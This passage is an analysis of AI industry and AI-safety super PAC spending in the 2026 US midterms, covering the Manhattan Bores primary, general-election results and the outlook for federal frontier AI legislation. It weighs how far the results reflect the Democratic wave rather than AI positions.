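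- **$50.7 million** is what Leading the Future and Public First spent in the primaries alone, by Sledge's count.
- **$100 million or $140 million** is what Leading the Future had to start with, depending on the report. Brookings gives the higher figure. This is money raised rather than spent, and the group finished with just over $20 million.

Leading the Future also spent about $10 million in the general election, bringing its total with the primaries to about $61 million. That leaves at most about $18 million of White's total for the populists, Public First's general-election campaigns and everyone else. The records may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an Intercept report that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

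AI groups supplied only about 2 per cent of outside spending on congressional races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts at $3.69 billion.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, while Fortune (2026) reports $27 million, apparently including other pro-safety super PACs.

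Neither network had backed Lasher, who told supporters that he would not take his cues from either. He had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for regulation. Unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser about to join OpenAI, suggested in an article reproduced by Encode AI that Lasher could be worse for the industry and that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

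Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash nearly elected him. His account fits Schattschneider's theory, since a powerful group attacked a little-known opponent in public and drew people to his side. But Bores also had $15 million of support, and little-known candidates often start low in the polls, so we can't tell from this race how much of his rise came from the backlash.

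### AI or the Democratic wave

In November Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in states as Republican as Kansas and South Carolina, which made anyone who had backed Democrats look shrewd. The table lists general-election candidates whom Gage names as backed by one of the two large networks, except Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
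|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | Ricketts won; De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost |

Candidates backed by Public First, the safety network, won five of nine races, and those backed by Leading the Future, the industry's network, won one of four. This gap is weak evidence that voters rewarded support for regulation, because party alone matches 12 of the 13 results. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The two networks faced each other in Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

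The same doubt applies to the populists' record. All 11 of their targets lost, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people were Republicans. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, and his is the only defeat that the wave can't easily explain.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found in an early count that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had favoured rapid AI development. This is weak evidence that the position hurt them unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If about 87 per cent of all House Republicans did, we would expect about 13 of any 15 picked at random to have favoured it too.

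Campaigns against data centres are also hard to judge. Sherrod Brown beat Husted after running advertisements that called him "the face of data centers in Ohio", and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on the issue. But Reason cites an analysis which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Republicans may have neutralised the issue by turning against data centres too, or Democrats may have used it mainly in difficult seats.

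NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points. But Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, shows Democrats ahead on almost every issue, so their lead on data centres doesn't mean the issue won them votes. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted Republican.

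The networks' choice of races also makes simple win rates misleading. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed the winner in every race except Bores's. Groups with nearly perfect records are probably choosing favourites. In the general election, Leading the Future went further and spent mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

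### Attention, allies and binding rules

The wider fight has brought more attention to AI and given safety advocates some allies in office, including Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills and is now going to Congress. It has not yet produced a federal law that binds frontier developers, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although he doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local contests.

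An AI safety law will need Republican support. The day after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to have perhaps 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster and even further from the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump. Public First had tried to build support in both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Advocates therefore have more allies in the Democratic majority but fewer among the Republicans, whose votes they still need.

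Party polarisation would make those votes harder to get. In Newsweek's pre-election ratings, Republican and Democratic legislators were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Voters in both parties oppose data centres, so legislators are more divided on them than the people they represent. If Democrats make AI a general attack on Trump and his donors, Republican legislators could split from Democrats on safety testing, as they have on data centres. A popular measure could then lose its majority, as in the example of the 100 voters.

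Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture, because many different kinds of Democrat won and voters will want policies that affect their daily lives. Cheaper electricity would do that more directly than an audit of a lab's safety plan. Since the election, the clearest move on frontier rules by a Democrat in Congress has been Lori Trahan's call for floor preemption. She was already working on the issue, so the election may have increased her influence more than it changed her aims.

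Safety advocates also disagree among themselves about whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). The first aim could benefit from a mass movement, while the second fits more easily with Anthropic's money and private negotiation. The employees' open letter in July had already made part of this argument public.

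Leading the Future, the industry's network, told reporters after the vote that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares", although Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might." Both networks now have a reason to spend less visibly, because Lasher won in Manhattan while publicly rejecting both.
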